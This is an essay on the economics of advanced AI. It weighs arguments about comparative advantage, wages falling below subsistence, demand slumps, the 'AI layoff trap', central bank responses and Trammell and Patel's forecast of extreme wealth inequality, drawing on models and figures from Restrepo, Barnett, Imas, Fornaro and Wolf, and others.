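A common argument is that people will always have work because of comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less to do it than someone else would. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour of typing costs the lawyer an hour of legal fees. Even people who are worse than AI at everything have a comparative advantage in something.

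The economics writer Noah Smith makes a widely discussed version of the argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on his blog Noahpinion. In his example, an AI doctor provides an appointment worth $1,000 and a human doctor provides one worth $200, but the same compute could do electrical engineering worth $2,000. Using it for medicine would produce $1,000 less value, so the human doctor keeps the job.

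The example depends on compute being scarce enough to cost $2,000. Suppose that patients value one AI appointment as much as five human ones, and that chipmakers expand supply until the compute for an appointment rents for $900. A human doctor can then charge at most a fifth of that, or $180. If the rent falls to $50, she can charge at most $10. She still has a comparative advantage and still has work, but a $10 fee may not cover her food and housing.

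In Restrepo's model, the total value that compute produces keeps growing, but the value of one more unit falls during a transition limited by compute and then levels off. It can rise again if science improves the technology, but abundance alone doesn't raise it. This conflicts with Smith's reply to the point about falling costs, which is that AI makes society richer, increasing demand for AI and pushing its opportunity cost up without limit.

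Smith's claim is conditional, as the 2026 repost emphasises. People keep good jobs if something limits AI that doesn't limit them, such as a shortage of chips. A shortage of energy or land wouldn't protect their jobs, because people need both as much as data centres do. If AI's owners could always turn more energy into more profit, they might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel, manufactured goods or food.

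Barnett (2025) develops this objection in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, using a standard equation in which output depends on labour, capital and land. If AGI can replace people in every task, deploying it amounts to increasing the supply of labour. The supply of land is fixed, so each worker, human or machine, has less of it. Without AI, wages have a floor, because workers who can't afford to eat die or have fewer children, and labour becomes scarce again. AI removes that floor, so wages could fall to the cost of running a machine that does the same work, which may be less than a person needs to stay alive.

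This depends heavily on what people buy. Suppose that land earns 5% of income, technology stays the same, and AI multiplies both the effective workforce and the stock of other capital by 100. In Barnett's equation, the wage then buys about 21% fewer goods overall. That would be painful, but most people in rich countries would survive it. But the rent on an acre rises to about 79 times its earlier level, so an hour's pay rents only a hundredth as much land as before. Better technology doesn't change that last figure, because in this equation it raises wages and rents in the same proportion. It helps workers only by letting them buy more of other things and live on less land, for example with higher-yielding crops or taller buildings.

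Competition for resources may be a distant problem. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources account for less than 5% of income today, and that this share isn't clearly rising. Humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth's surface. Smith adds that chip factories keep getting more expensive for reasons unrelated to energy, so chips may remain the tighter constraint. But scarce resources can eventually matter even if their share of income is modest. When Korinek and Suh gave a fixed resource 10% of income in their business-as-usual scenario, wages peaked after about ten years instead of rising forever.

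Barnett thinks that faster innovation could hold wages up for many years after AGI, but that innovation must eventually slow as it approaches physical limits. In January 2025, Barnett guessed that wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. These are personal estimates rather than model results, and they cover only wages. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), published by a company that aims to automate work, argues that most people would be better off even if wages fell, because they would have other income.

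Governments could also set legal limits on the energy and land that data centres use, as Smith proposes, so that enough remains for people. These limits would protect living standards directly and raise wages by keeping compute scarce. They would work only as long as governments maintained them against the wishes of AI's owners.

### The comparison with horses

Horses also had a comparative advantage, since they were better than engines at pulling carts relative to the other things they could do. The US horse population had nevertheless fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. Feed hadn't become too expensive, but horses also needed city land and human care, and Smith argues that they lost out because their owners could put both to more profitable use.

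Unlike horses, people can learn new trades and use new tools. They can also own AI systems, spend the proceeds on one another's services, and vote for laws that protect them. Learning and tools help with wages only while some well-paid task remains that AI can't do more cheaply. Ownership and votes help people whatever their labour is worth, but through property income and transfers. The comparison with horses is therefore a poor prediction of what will happen to people, but it does show that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living.

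*What about the horses*, by a blogger who had argued that AGI would not make human labour worthless, describes critics who largely accept that conclusion. They object that labour could still be worth less than it costs to stay alive.

### Work that people want from people

The ceiling on pay disappears if no amount of compute can reproduce the work, which in Restrepo's notation means α stays infinite. Football fans want to watch people, even if a match between robots may be impressive. Thompson and colleagues use sport as their example of work whose value depends on a human doing it, and for which it is hard to imagine an AI equivalent.

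Restrepo argues that there is less work of this kind than people think. Few people might insist on a human therapist's empathy if they could have an AI system that matched the world's best therapists, knew them perfectly and was available at any hour. Most parents would take a sick child to a far better AI doctor even if it lacked a human touch. On this view, the human element makes α very large, which raises the ceiling but does not remove it.

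Korinek and Suh consider jobs that society might reserve for people, such as priest, judge and lawmaker. With enough such jobs, labour would stay scarce and wages could keep growing even when machines could do everything. But these jobs might not stay reserved. If AI judges became demonstrably fairer than human ones, defendants might demand them, and robots might one day perform some personal services so well that customers couldn't tell the difference.

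Even where people insist on having a human do the work, the demand may not support many workers. In slides for the paper, Restrepo replies that human art and sport would compete with entertainment made by AI, and that if everyone came to value some art form almost without limit, only a few performers would earn growing wages. Similarly, Trammell and Korinek note that total spending on horses has fluctuated since the car arrived but has not approached zero. That money now supports far fewer horses, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, and no economic law ensures that there will be as many jobs as people who want them.

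This reply is stronger for sport and music than for care. Millions of people can watch the same footballer, but a childminder can look after only a few children at a time, so demand for childminding creates many jobs. Consumers also shift their spending towards health care, education and entertainment as they get richer, according to evidence that Thompson and colleagues cite. Restrepo's assumption of constant returns rules out this shift. If output grew tenfold and people spent a tenth of their income on services that only humans could provide, that spending would equal all of today's output. Most of it could go to wages, and average pay could be higher than now, even with a labour share below 10%.

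Nobody knows whether people would spend that much. That would depend partly on who received the income from AI, because a few very rich owners can use only so many childminders, nurses and teachers.

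## Who would buy the output: the 2026 argument over falling demand

Workers are also customers, so a collapse in wages could leave firms short of buyers. In February 2026, Citrini Research, a lesser-known investment research firm, published a story about this old worry. *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) is written as a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment is 10.2% and share prices are 38% below their peak. Citrini called it a scenario, not a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the story had helped cause that week's dip in share prices. Critics, including the trading firm Citadel Securities, replied within days. Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026) covered the firm's reply for Fortune.

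### Citrini's spiral

In the scenario, AI improves and companies lay off office workers, then spend part of the savings on more AI. The displaced workers spend less. Companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and automate further to protect their profits, which leads to more layoffs. Citrini Research calls this a feedback loop with "no natural brake". Ordinary recessions do have a brake. For example, when builders have put up too many houses, they stop, interest rates fall, and building eventually resumes.

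In this scenario, companies keep buying AI even when sales are weak, because it costs less than paying staff to do the same work. A company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen by $15 million.

Office workers also account for a large part of consumer spending. Citrini estimates that the top tenth of earners do more than half of US consumer spending, and that losing 2% of white-collar jobs would cut non-essential spending by 3% to 4%. Savings would hide the damage for two or three quarters. People who found new work would earn less, like a product manager on $180,000 who becomes an Uber driver on $45,000, and they would push down pay for those already doing that work. In Citrini's scenario, labour's share of GDP falls from 56% in 2024 to 46% in 2028.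 Defaults on loans to software companies, and then doubts about mortgages, spread the trouble through the financial system. Citrini argues that interest rate cuts could ease the financial problems but not the underlying one, which is that human thinking is no longer scarce.

The collapse in white-collar job openings that was due by October 2026 had not begun by then. Openings in finance and professional services rose that month, and unemployment was 4.0% in November. But the mechanism could still operate later or more slowly.

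Citrini's most quoted phrase is "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates among people. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, replies that no such output exists, because every dollar of output is income for somebody. If a cluster of chips in North Dakota does the work of 10,000 office workers, its owners receive the money it earns. They spend some and save the rest, and their savings can finance investment. Output cannot keep growing while every kind of spending shrinks, and Citrini's own story includes an enormous boom in data-centre construction, which is spending.

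The equality of output and income rules out Ghost GDP but not a slump, because the two are also equal in a depression, when both have fallen. Whether they would fall depends on how much the people who receive the income want to spend.

### Imas's model

A month before the Citrini memo, the economist Alex Imas worked out in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* what a collapse in demand would require. Imas begins with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Each owner wants at most ten fish and ten coconuts a day. When someone invents nets that fish by themselves, the workers all move to the coconut groves and may live better, because fish is now cheap. Then someone invents a machine that picks coconuts, and the workers have no work and no pay. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines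 stand idle.

The formal version has two kinds of spending. Fixed spending, F, doesn't depend on current income. The rest depends on the average marginal propensity to consume, m, which weights workers and owners by their shares of income. Firms produce only what people buy, so output Y equals total spending:

Y = F + mY, which gives Y = F / (1 − m)

Before AGI, labour receives 60% of income. Workers spend 90% of any extra income and owners 20%, and fixed spending is 38:

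m = 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.62

Y = 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100

After AGI, labour receives 5%. Prices have fallen by 30%, but fixed spending, measured in goods, has risen only to 40:

m = 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.235

Y = 40 / (1 − 0.235) ≈ 52

Output falls by almost half, although the economy could produce far more than before. Before AGI, people spent 62 cents of each extra dollar they received, whoever received those 62 cents spent 62% of them, and so on, so a dollar of fixed spending supported $2.63 of output. After AGI, it supports $1.31, because most of the money goes to owners, who spend little of it.

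A much smaller shift would also cause a deep recession if nothing offset it. If labour's share fell from 60% to 50%, a drop as large as Citrini's, output in this example would fall to about 89.

### What owners would do with the money

The result depends on people wanting little more as goods get cheaper. Imas gives the example of artificial light, whose real price fell by a factor of about 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, while its use rose by much less. But demand for one product is weak evidence about demand for everything people might buy. After a 30% fall in prices, the money that once bought 38 units of goods buys 54. If households kept spending that money, output would be 71 instead of 52. Output would stay at 100 if fixed spending doubled to about 76.

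Owners could also spend more of what they earn. With fixed spending at 40, output would stay at 100 if they spent 58% of their extra income instead of 20%. Imas doubts that they would run out of things to want, since earlier generations never imagined air conditioning, cosmetic surgery or video games. Future owners might pay for longer lives or virtual worlds.

Evidence on today's owners supports Imas's low figure. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) puts the consumer spending that results from an extra dollar of AI-related share value at about 1.6 cents, a figure it uses to test a model. A dollar of shares might earn only five or six cents a year, so if the 1.6 cents is also a yearly amount, owners spend something like 30% of the return. But the figure comes from people who already hold shares in an ordinary economy, and may not apply to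 people whose incomes have multiplied.

Owners could use the money they don't spend on themselves to buy new machines, which somebody has to produce. The simple model sets investment at zero, so output has to fall until total saving is zero. Imas therefore adds investment, at 15% of output before AGI. To keep output at 100 after wages fall, investment would have to exceed 50% of output. Otherwise output drops to about 37. The figure of 37 follows if fixed spending is 23 and investment stays at 15% of output, since 23 / (1 − 0.235 − 0.15) ≈ 37.

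Half of output is a lot to invest, but an economy building AI and robots might find uses for that much investment. A data centre can serve firms that build other data centres, power stations or laboratories. Albrecht points to the hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies already spend on such projects. But investors expect a return, so somebody must eventually want what the new machines make. Investment can continue without mass consumers if the machines' owners want that output. Otherwise, expected sales are weak, firms stop building, and the slump gets worse.

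Albrecht answers the claim that the spiral has no brake by pointing to falling prices. Cheaper software cuts the revenue of the company that sells it, but also the costs of the companies that buy it. If those companies pass on the savings, their customers have more money for other things. This works well for people who keep their incomes. But the product manager whose pay falls from $180,000 to $45,000 needs prices to fall by 75% to buy as much as before, and the mortgage payment stays the same.

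Imas thinks negative growth is unlikely, because it would require nearly complete automation, owners who have enough of everything, too few investments and governments that do nothing. Each of these is conceivable, but all four together are much less likely. Imas still expects weak demand to hold growth below the more optimistic forecasts, and suggests giving everyone a stake in a public investment fund so that people without wages can still buy things.

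### The AI Layoff Trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) show in *The AI Layoff Trap* why firms may not stop layoffs in time, even if they can see that they will lose customers as a result. The paper cites the payments company Block, which cut nearly half its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

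Suppose ten identical firms sell to the same customers. A worker costs $100 per task and AI costs $30, so automating the task saves $70. The displaced worker recovers $30 of the lost $100 through a new job or benefits, so their income falls by $70. Workers spend half their income on these firms' products, so each automated task reduces the ten firms' combined sales by $35. The firm that automates keeps the whole $70 saving but bears only a tenth of the lost sales, or $3.50.

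What stops firms from automating everything is that some tasks are hard to hand over to AI. Suppose the cost of fitting AI to the next task rises by $1 for every 1% of tasks already automated. Each firm continues until that cost equals its saving minus its own lost sales:

$70 − $3.50 = $66.50, so it automates 66.5% of tasks

If the firms decided together, they would count all the lost sales:

$70 − $35 = $35, so they would automate 35% of tasks

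Stopping at 35% automation would raise profit by about $6 per task compared with not automating at all. At 66.5% the gain is only about $1, so competing to automate hurts the owners as well as the workers. An agreement to stop at 35% wouldn't hold, because each firm would gain by breaking it whatever the others did. A monopoly wouldn't have this problem, and more competition makes it worse, since each firm then bears a smaller part of the lost sales.

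Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the sales the firm takes from its rivals, here $31.50. The firm then counts $3.50 of lost sales and $31.50 of tax, and stops automating at 35%. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed making polluters and others pay for the harm they impose. Other taxes on AI may not have this effect. A tax on profits, for example, takes the same percentage whatever the firm decides, so the most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable afterwards.

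Universal basic income works similarly in their model. It doesn't change a firm's decision to automate, because everyone receives the same payment with or without a job, so it adds the same amount to sales whether or not the firm replaces the next worker. Payments that go only to displaced workers, such as wage insurance, do change the decision, because they replace part of the spending that a layoff would remove. If displaced workers recovered all their income, the choices firms made separately would also be best for them as a group. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that workers in past waves of displacement suffered large and lasting losses.

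In *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, the basic-income campaigner Scott Santens objects that the model finds no effect of basic income on behaviour because it defines basic income as a payment that has none. Santens argues that a secure income lets people retrain, start a business or wait for a better job, and so recover more of their lost earnings. That is possible, but Santens's evidence is weak. Alaska's annual payment to residents had no effect on overall employment, which suggests that cash doesn't stop people working, but not that it helps displaced workers earn more.

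Santens has a better point in proposing a dividend that rises with automation rather than staying constant. Each wave of layoffs would raise the payment and so replace some of the lost spending. Even if a basic income doesn't slow automation, it can still pay for food. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas agree that it would raise living standards, and say that their result does not apply to every design.

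The model also shows less about unsold goods than its name suggests. Its firms earn less money but still sell everything they make, because the price falls until buyers take it all. In the basic version, AI does each task more cheaply but produces nothing extra, so consumers lose nothing if firms hold back automation. In a version where AI does produce more, firms automate even more, hoping to win customers from one another. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that counting in money then understates what people gain from having more goods.

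The basic model also doesn't track the owners' profits once they leave the industry. If owners spend some of their profits on the industry's products, the gap between 66.5% and 35% narrows but doesn't close. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas believe a model of many industries would show greater harm, because laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. But owners' spending and investment would also reach other industries and could offset some of that loss.

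The case for the tax is therefore narrower than the case for helping displaced workers. The tax would require officials to measure how many tasks each firm has automated, which is hard when one person with AI does what five people did before. It could also send the work abroad. Falling profits alongside mass layoffs would be a sign that firms were caught in the trap. Neither Block's cuts nor the slow hiring of 2026 amounts to that, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a vulnerability, not a crisis under way.

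### Robots Are Us and the shortage of savings

Imas's slump comes from too much saving, whereas the trouble in *Robots Are Us*, a 2015 paper by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs, comes from too little. People in the paper's model live for two periods. They work and save when young, then spend everything when old. Young people's savings pay for the economy's machines. Firms use these machines, along with software, to make goods (which the paper calls "corn"), while people provide services ("prayers") without machines.

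If a new technology makes software last longer, programmers are at first in great demand because their work stays useful for years. Their wages rise, the young save more, and the economy grows. Then old software piles up, and firms need less new software. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, describes today's programmers as competing with dead ones. IBM's chess computer beat the world champion in 1997, and nobody has needed a new program to beat people at chess since.

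Programmers then move into services and push down wages there too. Young people earn less, so they save less, and the next generation inherits better software but fewer machines to run it on. In one simulation that Imas reports, people save little and the share of software that survives from one period to the next rises from zero to 70%. National income first grows by 7.8%, then drops to 4.2% below its starting level. The stock of machines and other physical capital shrinks by 65%, and wages fall by 25%. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology makes people permanently better off.

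Output falls here because the economy has too few machines, not because machines stand idle for lack of customers. Giving money to people who will spend it at once, which would help in Imas's slump, could make this problem worse. The remedy is to get some of the gains to people who will save them. In a related paper, *Robots*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) find that redistribution between generations can let everyone benefit from more productive robots. They also find that in some cases small improvements in robots make people worse off in the long run while large ones make them better off.

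The result depends on whether owners run down their wealth. Kotlikoff contrasts the model with more common ones, in which families behave as if they lived forever, so parents pass on their gains and the young inherit enough to keep the machines. Kotlikoff, who says journals have repeatedly rejected *Robots Are Us* as too conjectural, considers that much generosity unrealistic. But owners could preserve capital without being generous. If very rich people accumulate wealth they never spend, the machines remain when they die, whoever inherits them. Owners who hoard their income can't also consume the capital stock, so Imas's slump and this decline are unlikely to have the same cause at the same time.

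Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, which would give governments and pension funds time to build up savings. The model's results are a warning about what later generations might inherit and offer little evidence about the next few years.

### What central banks could do

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), from Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, directly answers Citrini's claim that lower interest rates would not help. Like Imas, Fornaro and Wolf use a model in which workers and owners have different spending habits. Workers spend all their wages, while owners enjoy holding wealth and save a growing share of their income as they get richer. Fornaro and Wolf then simulate the same wave of automation under different central bank policies. Owners' share of income rises from 40% to 43%, and what the economy could produce at full employment rises by 10%.

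In one version, the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged. Consumer spending falls because income has moved to people who save more of it. Firms expect weak sales, so they don't invest more even though machines have become more useful. Output eventually settles about 7% below its starting level. If output started at 100 units, owners now receive 43% of 93, the same 40 units as before, so workers bear the whole loss.

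In another version the central bank adjusts the interest rate to keep everyone employed. A lower rate makes saving less attractive to owners and investment cheaper for firms. Output rises by 10% in the long run.

| | Before automation | Real interest rate held fixed | Full employment maintained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 40 | 47 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 53 | 63 |

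Workers in the full-employment version still lose at first, because their share of income falls immediately while new machines take years to build. Eventually their smaller share is worth more than their old one. The slump therefore comes from automation combined with a central bank that doesn't respond to unemployment, and real central banks do respond. Fornaro and Wolf say they are not predicting a slump or calling it the most likely outcome.

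Central banks might not be able to respond enough to falling demand. When machines take over tasks, firms want fewer workers at the old wage. Full employment then requires real wages to fall, but employers rarely cut dollar wages, so prices have to rise instead. In the model, this makes the early phase of automation inflationary, and a central bank that insisted on stable prices would have to accept unemployment. The economy could have fast productivity growth, a weak job market and high inflation at the same time. The United States had slow hiring and 3.7% inflation in November 2026 but not fast productivity growth, so it doesn't yet fit this description well.

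The problem reverses after the investment boom ends, when weak spending by workers pushes the interest rate needed for full employment below its old level. If that rate is negative, the central bank may be unable to reach it, because people can hold cash instead of lending at a loss. Economists call this a liquidity trap. Fornaro and Wolf simplify by not letting the real rate go below zero. In practice, inflation of 2% lets a central bank bring the real rate down to about −2%, so it has somewhat more room to cut than in their simulation.

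Governments can help by subsidising employment or cutting taxes on wages. Either policy restrains prices by making workers cheaper to hire and supports spending by raising workers' incomes. In the model, owners pay for the subsidy. When everyone already has a job, the extra spending raises interest rates and crowds out some investment, so the subsidy works best in a slump.

All of this concerns a shift of three percentage points in income shares. Imas's example has a shift of 55 points, and no central bank has dealt with anything like it. The model also assumes there are some tasks that only people can do, so full employment still means paid work for everyone who wants it. If AI could do every task, a central bank could try to keep the machines in use, but that wouldn't make people's work valuable.

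### Growth that most people couldn't buy

Preventing a slump would do little for most people if labour's share fell to 5%. In Imas's example, workers receive 60 units of income before AGI and fewer than 3 after the collapse in demand. If lower interest rates, new investment or new luxuries then restored output to 100, workers would receive 5. If output doubled to 200, they would receive 10. Output would have to reach 1,200, twelve times its original level, for them to receive 60 again.

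| | Output | Labour share | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Demand collapses | 52 | 5% | 2.6 |
| Output recovers | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Output doubles | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Output grows twelvefold | 1,200 | 5% | 60 |

In the economy where output doubles, firms have plenty of customers. Owners buy houses, medical treatment and entertainment, and AI companies buy chips, power stations and robots. Producers therefore make more of these things and less of what ordinary families used to buy. A supermarket chain might close while construction companies have record orders. Cheaper goods would help workers, but workers would also have to compete with rich buyers for land and energy. Imas warns against using GDP to judge the effects on people's welfare, since GDP could rise throughout.

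The need for customers gives businesses only a weak incentive to share the gains, although people sometimes argue that it will force them to. In the example of the ten firms, if one firm gives its workers $100 of its profits, they spend $50 of it in the industry, and a tenth of that, $5, comes back to the firm as sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no firm would share profits voluntarily for this reason. If all ten firms shared profits, they would still get back only $50 of every $100.

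In Fornaro and Wolf's model, owners receive 40 units in a slump and 47 at full employment, so they would have some reason to support policies that keep people spending. They would have no such commercial reason in a growing economy that sells mainly to the rich, and most people's incomes would then depend on what they owned or what the government paid them.

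## Who would own the wealth: Trammell and Patel's forecast of extreme inequality

If wages shrank to a small part of income, most of the rest would go to whoever owned the machines. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) predict that unless governments redistributed wealth, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when machines replaced human labour, or to their heirs. The title refers to *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) by the French economist Thomas Piketty. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

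### Why saving by the rich used to raise wages

Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Rich people save more of their income than poor people do, and they earn higher returns. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, American universities with larger endowments tended to earn higher returns on them. Piketty's explanation was that large funds can hire better managers and choose from more investments.

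Trammell and Patel accept both points but add that concentrated ownership makes incomes unequal only if the thing owned earns a lot. Two companies produce 60% to 80% of America's carrots, and this hardly affects inequality because carrots are a small part of the economy. Capital has historically received 20% to 40% of income in developed countries. Piketty's argument depends on that share rising as the rich accumulate more.

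While labour and capital are complements, it falls instead, because each extra machine earns less for its owner and makes workers' time more valuable. Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. If the owners dig until they have twice as much water to sell, and the price drops by two thirds, their combined income falls by a third and everyone else gets cheap water.

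Piketty believed that capital had been replacing labour more easily than this for centuries. Most economists disagreed, for reasons that Trammell and Patel list. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital is not a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States. Among the most technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour. But if 100 workers shared an economy with robots that did the work of 1,000, making the robots 1% better would be worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers, so inventors would concentrate on the robots. And if machines could have multiplied without needing more workers, better technology should have made growth accelerate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady.

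Piketty's main evidence came from mid-twentieth-century Britain and France, which had less capital relative to output than they had before or have now. If capital and labour were complements, scarce capital should have earned a larger share of income, but it earned a smaller one. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that the amount of capital and its share of income moved in opposite directions once he left out housing and properly accounted for wear and changing prices.

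Most of the evidence supports Trammell and Patel's account of the past, but it is little help in predicting the future, because the studies behind it measured how well machines such as looms, trucks and office computers replaced people. Trammell and Patel ask what happens under "full automation", when plentiful machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute. People may still work then and even earn high wages. But robots can build and staff new robot factories, so an extra robot stays useful however many there are. Saving by the rich then no longer drives down the return on capital, and nothing stops capital's share of income from rising.

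### Who owns what in the United States

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone held the same mix of assets and all income came from capital, the US Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, its current level for wealth.

It would probably rise further, because the assets that AI makes more productive have fewer owners than wealth in general. Trammell and Patel base the figure of over 0.9 for publicly traded shares on who held them in 2023. The last column of the table shows what each group would receive if shares paid the average household $100,000 a year.

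| Households by wealth | Share of publicly traded stock | Average payment per household |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | $5.4 million |
| Next 9% | 39% | $433,000 |
| Next 40% | 6% | $15,000 |
| Bottom 50% | 1% | $2,000 |

Most households in the bottom half would not get even $2,000, because they own no shares. Beren (2026), in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly*, reports that the proportion of families owning shares, including through funds and retirement accounts, has fallen from 58% in 2022 to 56%.

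Wealth has become more concentrated as share prices have risen. The richest 1% held 22.5% of US wealth in 1990 (CT Mirror, 2026) and now hold 32.5%, while the bottom half holds 2.3% (Beren, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, 2026). The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) found that income inequality fell slightly over that period, even as the median net worth of the richest tenth of families rose by 31% to $3.6 million (ABC News, *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds*, 2026). Wealth and income inequality can diverge because most families still live on wages, and a rise in share prices adds nothing to income until the owner sells. That difference would disappear if wages stopped being the main source of income.

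Many families outside the top tenth own a home, but Trammell and Patel don't expect this to help them much. Property makes up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. An ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy, and very rich people won't compete to buy a million family homes around Kansas City. The land underneath isn't worth much in itself either. The median US house price, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The rest of a house's price is for the ageing building and, in cities, for being near other people, which would matter less if people no longer commuted to jobs.

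Still, homeowners who have paid off their mortgages don't have to pay rent, whatever happens to the price of their house. If demand from data centres and robot factories eventually made land expensive, they would be much safer than tenants. But owning a house won't give them a share of the income from AI.

Private companies are even harder for ordinary savers to own. The share of US corporate capital in private companies rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% when Trammell and Patel wrote. More of a company's value now lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess and the company wants to keep secret. Only large investors can pay to examine a company closely before they buy. New companies often grow fastest while they are still private, so founders, early employees and a few large investors receive most of the gain. Trammell and Patel add that companies would have less reason to list on a stock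 exchange if ordinary people had hardly any money to invest.

Their example of a company that ordinary savers couldn't invest in was Elon Musk's AI company xAI. It has since become part of SpaceX, which began trading on the stock market in June 2026. CT Mirror reports that Musk became the world's first trillionaire that day, so small investors could buy in only after much of the growth had happened. In a 2026 interview with Patel and Alex Imas, Trammell was less worried about private markets than in the essay. Trammell said that private companies made up well under 20% of the market value of sizeable US companies, and that AI could make it cheaper for them to go public.

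### How fortunes would pull apart

Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini might settle at 0.95 after full automation. They offer the number as an illustration and don't derive it from a model. It is slightly higher than the Gini for ownership of publicly traded shares, which makes sense if the most valuable new companies have even fewer owners. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

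Inequality would stop growing only if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, and if nobody suddenly lost a fortune. Suppose one family starts with $100,000, earns 8% a year and reinvests half of what it earns. Another starts with $10 million, earns 10% and reinvests four fifths. The first fortune grows by 4% a year and the second by 8%. After 50 years, the first family has about $710,000 and the second about $470 million, so the second is 660 times as rich as the first, up from 100 times at the start.

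Fortunes already grow at different rates, but today people without capital can catch up by saving from their wages or founding companies. Trammell and Patel expect both routes to close once AI systems do the work and start the companies, since the owners of those systems would keep the profits. For a similar reason, poor countries would lose their main way of catching up. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back, so more parents might use trusts that stop their heirs from spending the capital.

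How people invest would also matter, because taking too little risk would leave them behind and repeatedly betting everything would eventually ruin them. The Kelly rule, a formula from gambling theory, gives the share of a fortune to bet each time so that it grows fastest in the long run. In Trammell and Patel's forecast, wealth ends up with people who start out very rich, save nearly everything, invest roughly as this rule recommends and can make their heirs do the same.

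This forecast assumes that people, not AI systems, will still own the capital, and that governments will still enforce property rights after such a large change. Trammell and Patel propose a steep tax on capital, coordinated between countries so that owners can't escape it by moving their investments.

### Albrecht's reply

Ten days later, Albrecht (2026) objected in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that a rising capital share is very different from a share of 100%. Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will make machines much better substitutes for people. Capital's share might then rise from 30% to 40% or even 70% and stay there, which would still leave labour with a substantial income. According to Albrecht, labour's share reaches zero only if machines substitute perfectly for people or if capital never stops growing relative to labour.

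Perfect substitution requires an infinite elasticity, and the spread of AI might raise the elasticity well above 1 while leaving it far from infinite. Albrecht goes too far in saying that perfect substitution would leave people with no comparative advantage in anything, making their work worthless however much capital there is. In Restrepo's model, compute can replace human work perfectly, but people still earn whatever their work saves in compute. Labour's share tends to zero only because compute keeps growing. Endless growth of capital is therefore the condition that matters, whether substitution is perfect or the elasticity is finite but above 1.

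Albrecht explains why capital might stop growing by comparing it to water in a leaky bucket. Saving pours water in, while wear and obsolescence let it out, and a full bucket leaks more than an almost empty one. Capital stops growing when new investment only just replaces what is lost. To keep it growing, one more machine must always earn enough to attract savers, however many machines already exist:

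yearly earnings per dollar of new capital > depreciation + what savers require for waiting

Savers might require 3% to 5% a year to put off spending their money. Depreciation includes the value a machine loses when a better one comes out, and this loss could be very large for AI. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that graphics chips lose 30% of their value each year. If savers require 3%, a $1,000 chip must earn $330 a year. If there are eventually so many chips that one more would earn only $320, investors replace old chips but don't add to the total. By then, capital's share of income might be 70% or 80%.

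So the rapid progress that lets machines replace people also raises the return that investors need. Albrecht acknowledges that robots able to build other robots would work in the opposite direction, by making machines cheaper or by supplying energy and materials that would otherwise run short. He doesn't claim to know which effect is larger. He objects that Trammell and Patel go straight from easier substitution to an economy without labour income, when the world could spend decades in between. During those decades, he argues, their tax on capital would lower wages.

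### What Trammell and Patel can answer

Inequality could break all records long before labour's share reached zero. Suppose capital earned 70% of income, which Albrecht considers possible. If capital income were as unequal as shareholdings are now, wages were as unequal as today's incomes, and the same people came out on top in both, the income Gini would be:

0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.42 ≈ 0.76

That is far above South Africa's 0.63, though it would be somewhat lower if some people with high wages owned little. Albrecht's objection is stronger against the claim that the gap would widen for ever, because in his intermediate case capital eventually stops growing and labour keeps a stable share.

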